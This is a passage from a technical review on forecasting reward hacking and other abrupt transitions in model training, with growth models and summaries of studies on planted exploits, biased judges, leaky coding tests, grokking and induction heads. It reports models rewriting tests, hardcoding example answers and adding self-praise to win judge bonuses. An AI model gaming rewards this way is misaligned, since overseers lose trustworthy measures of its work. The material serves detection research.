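The exploit's resting share is also a simpler signal. If m is small, this share grows about tenfold as s moves from −0.05 to −0.005, so for anyone who can recognise the exploit, counting its occurrences would give a clearer warning than the autocorrelation.

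The exploit may take over long after the bifurcation. If s rises by 0.0001 per step and m is 10⁻⁶, the exploit appears about once in eight steps when s reaches zero, and in half of all rollouts about 400 steps later. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* describes a similar delay between the theoretical threshold and an observed outbreak. The delay leaves time to act, but by then an engineer would be detecting the exploit's growth rather than a loss of stability that precedes it.

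With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, s is positive when the exploit passes more often than the policy's other attempts. An exploit that always passes therefore has a positive s as long as honest attempts sometimes fail, unless something penalises it. A bifurcation requires s to start negative, so either the exploit must at first fail more often than honest work, or a penalty on it must stop working.

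Wu and Tang's coding models, which gave up rewriting the tests and later returned to it, may be an example of s changing from negative to positive. But the sign changed because the models discovered a way of rewriting the tests that worked. The retreat also lasted only about 15 steps, which is too short for a slow approach with measurable warning signals.

### An exploit that nobody has sampled yet

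Now let s be 0.05 throughout, but let p start at 10⁻⁶. With 1,024 rollouts a step, the exploit first appears after about 980 steps on average. Until then there is nothing to reinforce. The equation for p leaves out this delay because it treats p as a smooth quantity. It predicts that the exploit grows from the first step and reaches half of all rollouts after about 280 steps. Rad and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a behaviour with zero initial probability can't grow at all.

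Suppose the first hit raises the exploit's probability p to 10⁻³. With log-odds growth of 0.05 a step, p then reaches one half in about 140 steps. The size of the jump is an assumption, and a smaller one would mean waiting for more hits. But GRPO does strongly reinforce a rare success. If the exploit rollout is the only one in a group of 16 to earn the reward, its standardised score is √15, or about 3.9. If eight honest rollouts in the group also earn the reward, its score is only about 0.9.

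For most of this run, the measured share of exploits is zero, so its variance is zero and its autocorrelation is undefined. This is as true ten steps before the first hit as it is a thousand steps before. The share then passes 1% about 46 steps after the hit and 10% after about 94. Variance and autocorrelation rise during this climb, but only because exploits have already begun to spread.

Tracking other variables, such as the weights or the loss, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two runs have the same random seed and differ only in whether the grader has a loophole. Until a rollout uses the loophole, both runs receive the same rewards and make the same updates, so no statistic from the training log could tell them apart. This is a stronger obstacle than the one in noise-driven escape over a barrier, where someone who knows the barrier and the noise can at least calculate the risk.

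An estimate of how likely the policy is to produce the exploit could help, but this is difficult to get when the exploit is rare. In *reward hacking indicators*, the AI research group EleutherAI tried to estimate this for a 20-billion-parameter model that it was gradually fine-tuning on examples of exploits. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts at the test problems produced two exploits. Four types of exploit did not appear until at least checkpoint 25.

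The group then tried importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with text that made exploits more likely, then corrected for how improbable that text was. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the measured rate was about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates were too low because most early exploits didn't come from reasoning about exploits. In a later sample of 56 exploits, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The training here was supervised, but the same problem would arise in reinforcement learning if the policy found its exploits by chance.

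A similar pattern of discovery followed by repetition can occur without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played series of ten word-guessing games in which the solution was hidden somewhere they could find it. They often played several games before finding the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The weights didn't change during these games, so the result shows only how abruptly behaviour can change once an exploit is in the model's context.

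### A proxy that gradually stops tracking the goal

Reward hacking can also happen without a distinct exploit, when the true reward peaks and then declines while the proxy reward keeps rising, as in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment. Such a peak has no particular connection to the stability of training.

A simple example shows why. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. Suppose the proxy reward is highest at x = 2, but answers are actually best at x = 1. If training closes 1% of the remaining gap to x = 2 at each step, then

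dx/dt = −0.01(x − 2).

Starting from zero, the length passes its best value of 1 at about step 69, and true reward begins to fall. The recovery rate is 0.01 throughout, so the autocorrelation stays at 0.99. If the best length were 1.5 instead, true reward would peak at about step 139, but the training run would be exactly the same because true reward isn't in the update rule.

If engineers had measured true reward in many earlier runs, they might still find that it tends to peak after some pattern appears in the proxy reward or in the outputs. That pattern would be useful for forecasting, but the forecast would be based on the earlier measurements of true reward, not on a general theory of tipping points.

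### How fast do planted exploits grow?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides data for checking the model. The AI company trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run, with 128 rollouts per step. The table compares two predictions, both fitted to the word "forgotten", with the observed time until half of the stories contained the rewarded word. One prediction assumes constant log-odds growth, and the other includes the additional factor p(1 − p) from Rad and colleagues' law.

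| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to one half, observed | Constant log-odds growth | With additional factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 421 |

Constant growth fits the two more common words well but is too fast for the others, while the law with the additional factor is too slow for all of them. The change comes roughly where the word appears, on average, in less than one story per batch of 128. Prime Intellect describes a "search" phase that takes up most of the time needed for rare words, which fits the discovery case. However, the starting shares of the rarest words are uncertain. All five percentages match whole numbers of sightings in 640 stories, and if that was the sample, the share for "Tuesday"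 is based on a single sighting.

Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit's rarity can delay reward hacking but never prevent it. That goes further than the data, which include no rates below 0.16%. If an exploit appeared in one in a million rollouts, a run with 128 rollouts a step would need about 7,800 steps on average to sample it even once.

The company also tracked variance within groups of rollouts in another set of runs, where the secret word was "silver". The variance of the hidden reward started near zero, climbed steeply over about 20 steps, and peaked within two steps of the point where the word settled into more than half of the outputs. A yes-or-no reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of earning it, so the variance must peak when p is one half. The peak therefore coincides with the takeover and gives no advance warning of it.

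The honest task affected how fast "silver" spread. When the model had to pass every check on its writing to earn the visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and the word reached half of the outputs in 38 steps. When it could improve gradually on seven checks, this took 77 steps. Very easy tasks took 47 and 51. Dividing by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would help explain the pattern: if all rollouts earn the same visible reward, the secret word accounts for all the variation, so even a small bonus strongly reinforces it. The value of s can therefore change considerably during training, but as long as the word earns a bonus and carries no penalty, s stays positive and the change affects only the timing.

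### Biases planted in a judge

Wang and colleagues planted more realistic exploits in a test environment called CHERRL. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The four features were certain words (lexical bias), a warm closing phrase (tone), praise of the answer itself (self-praise) and a fixed three-part structure (format). They tried each feature with instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

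Each feature's odds ratio over the first 60 steps is above 1 if the feature occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it occurred less often.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
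| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that went with good answers took over earlier (rank correlation −0.83), though with six runs this falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers, while one that accompanies bad answers needs more exploration. The two latest onsets both come from self-praise, so some other property of self-praise could explain much of the pattern.

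Self-praise probably raised reward from the start, rather than first lowering it and later raising it. Its late onset was then due to rarity and slow growth, not a bifurcation. Answers with self-praise were less often good, but an odds ratio of 0.53 limits the difference to 16 percentage points, whatever the overall success rate. If a good answer scored 1 and a bad one 0, the average loss would be at most 0.16, well below the bonus of 0.5.

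The size of the bonus had less effect than the model predicts. For lexical bias on HealthBench, bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 gave onsets at steps 133, 91 and 70. If s were proportional to the bonus, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 should have cut the onset step by more than two thirds, but it fell by only about half. Once the words had reached 20% of outputs, their log-odds grew by 0.06 to 0.10 a step, close to the 0.05 in the illustration.

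The format bias on VerInstruct behaved differently, taking about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of outputs at all three bonuses, a growth rate of only 0.004. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. Learning to carry out an exploit can therefore take longer than finding it, and a constant s does not describe that well.

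The two runs without hacking were those for tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. That fits the discovery case, but a negative s would also explain the lack of hacking, for instance if a rigid three-part structure made medical answers much worse. Counting how often each feature appeared and comparing average rewards with and without it would help distinguish these explanations.

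### Why the initial hacking rate does not settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that the share of hacking before training didn't reliably predict its onset in their coding experiments. Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach the point where half of their rollouts hacked. Engineers could predict the onset from the initial share if hacking simply grew from that share at a fixed speed.

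The exploit-share model allows for this because the initial share enters only through its logarithm. Growing from a share p₀ to one half takes

ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s steps.

With p₀ = 1% and s = 0.05, the policy reaches the threshold in 92 steps. With p₀ = 0.1% and s = 0.1, it takes 69 steps. A policy that starts out hacking a tenth as often can therefore reach the threshold sooner if its exploit spreads twice as fast.

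When several kinds of exploit compete, their initial shares can also be a misleading guide to which one will dominate. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. Among programs that passed only those examples, flawed attempts at a real solution were relatively common at first, and programs that hardcoded the example answers were much rarer. The hardcoded programs nevertheless came to dominate training.

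Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, predicts when hacking will start by tracking the probabilities of correct, hacking and other rollouts for every training prompt. At each step, it draws a random batch of rollouts and updates these probabilities using two learned terms. One term, much like s, strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The other, like m, adds a new tendency to hack, but it depends on what the model has just done on other prompts. An exploit that succeeds on one problem can therefore spread to problems where the model has never used it.

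SimHack fits its simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicts when reward hacking will start in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The error in the median onset averaged 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. SimHack doesn't measure any recovery rate. It needs runs in which the exploit has already taken over and a detector that can label it, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has seen.

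They observed that more rollouts per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, which they attribute to earlier discovery of rare hacks. If the onset is a discovery, going from their default of 256 rollouts a step to their largest batch of 1,024 cuts the average wait for a one-in-a-million exploit from about 3,900 steps to 980. The larger batch would not change when a slowly drifting s crosses zero, which is the onset in the bifurcation case.

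Hacking also started earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct rollouts become rare once the hard problems arrive, so hacks have less to compete with. This would raise s late in the run. But a successful hack in these experiments earned the same reward as a correct program, so s was probably already positive. If so, the hard problems would make hacking spread faster without causing a bifurcation.

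### Rewarded mistakes that do not spread

A flaw in the reward can also persist without ever dominating the model's behavior. Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a standard collection of Python exercises. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. Five runs of 400 steps used these tests, and five others used a stricter set with about 105 tests per problem.

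Wrong programs that passed the weaker tests appeared from the first steps, but their share didn't grow. It stayed flat in a second model family and fell in a third. Of the 2,821 rewarded errors that Zhang audited in the first family, about 48% were genuinely wrong code, and the rest came from problems with the tests or remained unconfirmed. On new problems, the models trained with the weaker tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the others.

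One likely reason is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Training favours both over programs that fail, but neither over the other, so s between them is zero. The mistakes also had little in common. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so reinforcing one would do little to make the others more likely. Overwriting the tests, by contrast, is a single trick that works on many problems.

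Even a general trick may fail to spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced hacking in Qwen 3 models less readily than expected. EleutherAI suspects that these models usually don't carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. Deng and colleagues did get Qwen 3 models to hack, so the exploits or the training recipe may explain the difference as much as the models do.

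Zhang could predict before training how often each problem would reward wrong code, using sixteen programs per problem from the untrained model. The predictions ranked the problems with a rank correlation of 0.80. This required no time series, but it worked only because the mistakes were already common enough to appear in a small sample.

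## Have warning signals been found before grokking and similar transitions?

Several quantities change before small networks grok or learn to copy text, sometimes more than a thousand steps ahead. Researchers can produce these transitions at will, so they can test a signal against a known transition time. Few studies check how often the signal appears when no transition follows, and those that do often find false alarms.

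### Losses that start to move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, 2026) proposes tracking how a network's losses on individual examples vary together. A new skill affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together when training starts to move the weights in a direction that supports the skill. This should happen before the weights have moved far enough for the skill to work.

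To measure this, an engineer picks a fixed set of examples, the probe set, and records the loss on each one at regular intervals. The records in a sliding window give a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each loss and the covariance of each pair. The eigenvalues of the matrix show how much variation each independent pattern of movement carries. Hennick and Corlouer's main signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of these eigenvalues. It is zero when all patterns carry the same amount and large when one pattern dominates. They also compute the participation ratio,

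(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues),

which estimates how many patterns are active.

Three examples are enough to show how the two measures behave. Each loss here has a variance of 1 unless the row states otherwise.

| Losses on the three examples | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Correlation 0.2 | 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.08 | 2.8 |
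| Correlation 0.8 | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| Correlation 0.2, fluctuations twice as large | 5.6, 3.2, 3.2 | 1.28 | 2.8 |
| Independent, but each loss falls by 3 over the window | 3.25, 1, 1 | 1.13 | 2.2 |

The intended signal is a rise in the correlation between the three losses from 0.2 to 0.8, which may not show up in the average loss. If one loss moves against the other two, the eigenvalues are the same as when all three move together, but the variance of the average is only 0.16, compared with 0.33 for independent losses.

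The heat capacity also reaches 1.28 if the correlation stays at 0.2 and the fluctuations double in size, for instance because the learning rate has gone up. This doubling does not affect the participation ratio, and rescaling the matrix first would keep it from affecting the heat capacity. The last row shows a more serious problem. In a network that is learning gradually, a steady fall in all three losses looks like coordinated movement unless the analyst removes the trend.

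Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (the parts of a language model that copy repeated text) and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They report early warning in all four cases without tuning. In the deep linear networks, the losses began to fluctuate together as the weights turned towards a new direction, before the weights grew along it. The signal there detected a change that had already begun rather than the weakening of a stable state.

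Hennick and Corlouer also present a proof that the heat capacity rises before a transition. Even if the proof applies to real training, it doesn't limit how often the heat capacity rises when no transition follows. Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that they don't report a lead time, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with simpler signals.

The result also depends on the probe set, as Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. Suppose ten examples depend on the new skill and their losses reach a correlation of 0.8. In a probe set of just those ten, the heat capacity rises by 5.8. If the probe set also contains 990 unrelated examples, it rises by only 0.06. An engineer who knows which skill to expect can choose examples that depend on it, but an unexpected change may barely raise the heat capacity.

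### Curvature before grokking

Early work on grokking tried to predict whether it would happen, not when. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) compared runs with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. Oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps correlated with accuracy on unseen data after 10,000 steps.

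In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) looked for a signal that comes at a particular time before the transition. Xu trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on six problems in modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. The networks grokked on four problems and never on the other two.

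Xu's signal, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of two updates matters. The procedure takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. Without curvature, both routes end at the same place. The defect is

distance between the two end points / (length of step A × length of step B).

The alarm triggers when the defect exceeds both a fixed minimum and ten times its early level. In all 12 grokking runs, this happened 600 to 1,600 steps (mean 1,117) before accuracy on unseen data reached 90%. But the defect also rose to 30 to 50 times its early level on the two problems that the networks never grokked. It eventually grew at least 513-fold in every grokking run and at most 47-fold in the others, but Xu notes that this difference is clear only in retrospect, because the curves overlap early on.

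This differs from critical slowing down, in which the curvature along the weakening direction falls. The defect can also rise without any change in curvature. For small steps, the distance between the end points shrinks in proportion to the gradients, but the product of the two step lengths shrinks with their square. If both gradients become ten times smaller at the same curvature, the defect becomes ten times larger. Gradients usually shrink once a network has memorised its training data, which could account for part of the rise in both groups.

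Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extends the method to two other tasks: SCAN, in which the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, in which it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The warning came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, but it predicted the timing poorly. In three Dyck runs with the same settings, the warning came at step 200 each time, while grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs, the warning came at step 1,500, and grokking followed 2,500 steps later in one and 14,500 steps later in the other.

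Xu emphasises in both papers that lead time grows faster than the time to grokking. For SCAN, lead time is roughly proportional to grokking time to the power 1.18. An uninformative alarm that always sounded at step 1,000 would give a similar power, about 1.2, because it would come 700 steps before grokking at step 1,700 and 114,000 steps before grokking at step 115,000. A "95% advance warning window" in slow runs may therefore mean only that the alarm sounds early in every run.

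Xu also intervened in training by weakening, from step 500 onwards, the part of each gradient outside the 16 directions along which the weights had mainly moved in an earlier run. Removing three quarters of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while partial projection onto random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs, but so did confining training to 16 random directions. Pushing the weights in the direction given by the defect had no effect on grokking in modular arithmetic. On Dyck, a similar push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and on SCAN a large push prevented it within the available training time. These experiments suggest that movement outside the main directions matters for grokking, but they don't show that the defect distinguishes runs that will grok from runs that won't.

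### Changes in outputs and internal representations

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both false alarms and lead time. Wang and colleagues record the probability that a small transformer gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, and summarise the distribution of those probabilities at each step. Within each window of steps, they fit a linear rule that predicts the next summary from earlier ones. Their signal is the residual, the change in the summaries that the rule fails to reproduce.

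The test set had five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't. The table gives results for three alarm thresholds, each a multiple of the run's own baseline.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

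The middle rule was their main one. Four of its ten alarms (40%) were correct, compared with 29% of all runs that grokked, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a run would grok. The 95% interval for the rule's median lead time was 142 to 2,426 steps, and on another group of random seeds it detected no grokking runs.

A much simpler measure, the total size of the weights, was better at identifying which runs would grok. Across 22 runs, its largest value separated those that grokked from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the largest residual. But in a separate test, an alarm based on weight size detected none of the grokking runs, while the residual detected three quarters of them with a median lead of about 274 steps. The residual may therefore be more useful for finding when a run is changing than for deciding whether it will grok.

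In the same study, Wang, Ying and Kanamori tested stability almost directly by adding the same relative amount of noise to networks in windows with high and low residuals. The networks strayed about three times as far in the high-residual windows. The comparison used only four runs with high residuals and five with low ones, and it measured how far the disturbance spread rather than how long recovery took. Halving the learning rate when the alarm was triggered did not reliably speed up grokking, and one of the ten runs failed.

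Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. If direction k carries a share p_k of the variance and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −(sum of p_k × ln p_k) / ln d.

The entropy equals 1 when every direction carries the same share and 0 when one direction carries everything. In all ten runs on modular addition, it dropped sharply before grokking, an average of 1,020 steps ahead. Grokking came at step 14,360 on average, so the lead time was about 7% of the training steps before grokking.

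Truong and colleagues also propose a critical entropy of 0.609, but this is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so it can't give consistent advance warning. In a repeat with five seeds, three networks were still above 0.609 when they grokked. Their forecasting formula has a reported error of about 4%, but only immediately before grokking. Over the whole period before grokking, they recommend an interval of about 6,000 steps either way.

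The signal was less reliable in other settings. On a task about combining permutations, the sharp drop in entropy came before grokking in only five of ten runs. In a simpler network without attention, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed critical value, but the network did not grok in 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that the drop is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. As evidence that it is necessary, they show that mixing each example's internal activity with 10% of another's delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, though the mixing could have slowed learning in other ways.

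*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) tracks the second and third largest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the last 20 weight updates, and triggers an alarm when their ratio rises quickly. The alarm went off in all 15 grokking runs, typically at epoch 174, and in none of 15 control runs. But the controls differed from the grokking runs in one training setting, so the detector may partly be responding to that setting.

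### Is grokking really a phase transition?

Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a genuine phase transition. The answer matters less for prediction than the term "phase transition" suggests, although warning signals might seem more plausible if grokking is one.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a standard method from physics to test whether grokking is a true phase transition. A true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, while a smooth change stays gradual. They train networks on addition modulo a prime and treat the prime as the system size. For each prime, they vary the share of all possible sums included in the training data, with 50 seeds per setting.

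Networks trained on a larger share of the sums had more concentrated internal activity. This change was sharper for larger primes, and the curves for different primes crossed at a share of about 0.4. The peak variation between seeds also grew with the prime without levelling off. These results favour a real transition over the one smooth alternative tested, but they don't show whether the state changes continuously or jumps.

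Other researchers compare grokking to glass, which moves towards equilibrium extremely slowly. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises their view that solutions that work on unseen data occupy far more of the weight space than memorising ones, and that the training loss falls steadily on the way to them, but the network still takes a long time to reach them. If so, no stable state has to disappear, and critical slowing down need not occur.

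A third group of studies treats grokking as a brief critical state. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) look for this state in the geometry of the gradients. One of Wang's tasks has only four examples, used for both training and testing, so that experiment shows abrupt learning rather than grokking.

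Bi and colleagues compare runs with different settings, as Pan and colleagues did with network sizes, so even a clear result wouldn't show that a warning signal appears within a single run. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) similarly tests whether grokking takes longer in runs with weight decay closer to a critical value.

### Scoring a warning as a forecast

Howe's study of induction heads comes closest to a proper test of a warning system. When a token (a word or part of one) appears a second time, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and predicts it again. This copying relies on an earlier component, the previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it. Howe asks whether the formation of the previous-token head predicts when copying will appear.

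Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the random seed. The event to be predicted was the model's loss on repeated text falling at least 2 nats below its loss on other text at two consecutive evaluations. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal was the previous-token head's score reaching 0.10.

The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15% of the training time up to the event, and always at least 825 steps before it. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, so runs with earlier alarms also tended to learn to copy earlier. Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the best threshold found in hindsight. That alarm had the same rank correlation but a median lead of just 50 steps, because it detected copying as it appeared. A high correlation doesn't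 by itself show that a signal gives useful warning.

Howe used half of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast with a window of about 300 steps. The event fell inside this window in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It succeeded in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

The rule did not hold at other learning rates or batch sizes. Halving either one more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a range, predicting the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This worked in all five new runs at another learning rate, but it is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule predicts copying between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while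 the new one predicts it between about 6,100 and 7,500, a range nearly as wide as the whole spread in the original 30 runs.

Howe also checked the order of events in seven series of public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 language models. The previous-token head came first in each family. In OLMo-2 it was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model couldn't yet copy. These models can't be used to test whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds, because there is usually only one run for each set of settings, and the saved checkpoints are far apart.

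### Runs in which the event cannot happen

Howe tested for false alarms in 15 runs where induction could not develop, and found none. Ten of the models were trained on text without repetition, where copying does not help prediction. The other five had only one layer, too few to build an induction head.

That result depended on the language. In the original text, a previous-token head was useful only for exploiting repetition, so a model with no repetition to exploit never formed one. Howe therefore designed a "trap language" in which knowing the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction. In each of ten runs where induction was still impossible, the alarm went off between steps 650 and 4,400, because the previous-token head had formed to help with ordinary prediction.

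Howe fixed the alarm by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The early copying signal was also unreliable on its own, giving temporary false alarms in two of ten runs. Together, the two conditions gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction could develop, the combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before the event, and the order of the alarms across runs matched the order of the events exactly. Howe had specified the combined alarm before running the test.

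A more general signal failed a similar test. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, a spectral measure that could be computed without the correct answers looked like the best signal and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs, it gave false alarms where the network had learned the wrong structure. Within individual runs, it mostly detected Howe's own intervention in training rather than the approach of grokking.

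### Rules for a fair test

These failures suggest several rules for testing any warning signal, including one for reward hacking. Most come from Howe.

1. Define the event in advance, with a fixed threshold. Howe at first used half of each run's own maximum, but one unusually high value late in a run moved the event.

2. Include runs without the event, and record why it didn't happen. If a run simply ended too soon, an alarm may have been correct. Runs in which the event is impossible provide clearer evidence, especially if they contain something that resembles its early stages.

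3. Report lead time at a stated false-alarm rate. Howe sets a limit of 5% and requires at least five runs without the event in each part of the data. That is enough for a basic check but not for confirming a rate that low. If no alarm sounds in 33 such runs, the number in Howe's main series, the true rate could still be almost 9%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm.

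4. Report lead time and rank correlation together. The loss-based alarm had an excellent rank correlation and almost no lead, while Xu's alarm often had a long lead but was a poor guide to when grokking would follow.

5. Fix every threshold, then test the rule once on new runs. At least some of them should use different training settings, since a rule can otherwise succeed by learning the usual timetable.

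### General signals and known precursors

An engineer can compute the spectral heat capacity, the commutator defect, the residual and the spectral entropy without knowing how the new behaviour works, which would be valuable for detecting something unexpected. But these signals respond to many kinds of reorganisation, and none has yet shown both a useful lead time and a low false-alarm rate in a blind test on varied runs.

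The previous-token head is a precursor of one particular ability, and it gives much better forecasts because earlier research had worked out how induction heads depend on it. Even then, a component can form for another reason, as happened with the trap language. Howe's grokking experiments also suggest that knowledge of the particular transition improves forecasts. A forecaster that combined several general and task-based signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under familiar conditions, but failed once interventions changed the usual relation between weight size and grokking. A simpler alarm that used what Howe knew about that relation still gave 12,400 steps of warning.

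Howe accepts that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models usually have one run and no blocked version to compare it with. Howe recommends that these developers build collections of blocked runs. For reward hacking, the natural blocked run would have the same seed and settings but a grader with no loophole.

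## Does the local learning coefficient move before a transition?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) often changes while a network goes through a transition, but nobody has yet shown that it changes early enough to predict one. The LLC measures how much room there is to change a network's weights without increasing the loss. It is the main tool of developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training.

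The LLC generally doesn't give the same warning as variance and autocorrelation. All three depend on the shape of the loss landscape around the current weights, but the LLC hardly responds to the gradual flattening that causes critical slowing down.

### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through a volume. Take a minimum w* of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks roughly as

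V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Sometimes a power of ln(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, which doesn't affect λ.)

If there is one weight, w, and the loss is w², the region with loss below ε runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^½, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ = ¼. A direction along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that the region shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so the minimum is degenerate. Lau and colleagues also read the LLC as a measure of complexity, because specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time a small ε is halved.

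The exponent λ doesn't depend on the curvature h as long as h is positive. If the loss is hw²/2, the region where the loss is below ε has length 2√(2ε/h), which grows as h falls, but λ stays at ½. The exact LLC changes only if h reaches zero and a higher power of w, such as w⁴, becomes the leading term. At a fold bifurcation, the LLC is undefined because w* is no longer a minimum.

### Estimating it with a tethered sampler

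Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. The sampler starts at w*. At each step it follows the gradient on a random batch, adds random noise and moves slightly back towards w*, as if on a tether. After enough steps, it visits weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where n is the number of training examples, β controls how much the loss counts and γ is the strength of the tether. The estimate is

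nβ(E[L] − L(w*)),

where E[L] is the average loss over the samples. If the loss barely rises as the sampler wanders, the LLC is low.

The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. The product nβ controls how strongly the loss affects the sampler's movement relative to the noise, and Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n. If γ is too low, the sampler may drift to weights with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can become negative. If γ is too high, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, and the samples provide little information about the landscape.

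Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable, so the estimate is too high or the run fails. The estimate must also exclude the early samples, known as burn-in, because the average loss is still rising while the sampler spreads out. In their main tests, Lau and colleagues kept only the last 10% of each run.

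This procedure has an advantage over watching the fluctuations of training itself because the analyst supplies the noise. Changing training's learning rate or batch size, or switching to Adam, therefore doesn't change the LLC estimate at a given set of weights, though it can change which weights training reaches. Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum ended up with a lower LLC.

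### Why it reacts later than variance

For a single direction with loss hw²/2, the estimate has an exact formula. The sampler's positions follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average rise in loss is h/2 times that variance. Multiplying by nβ gives

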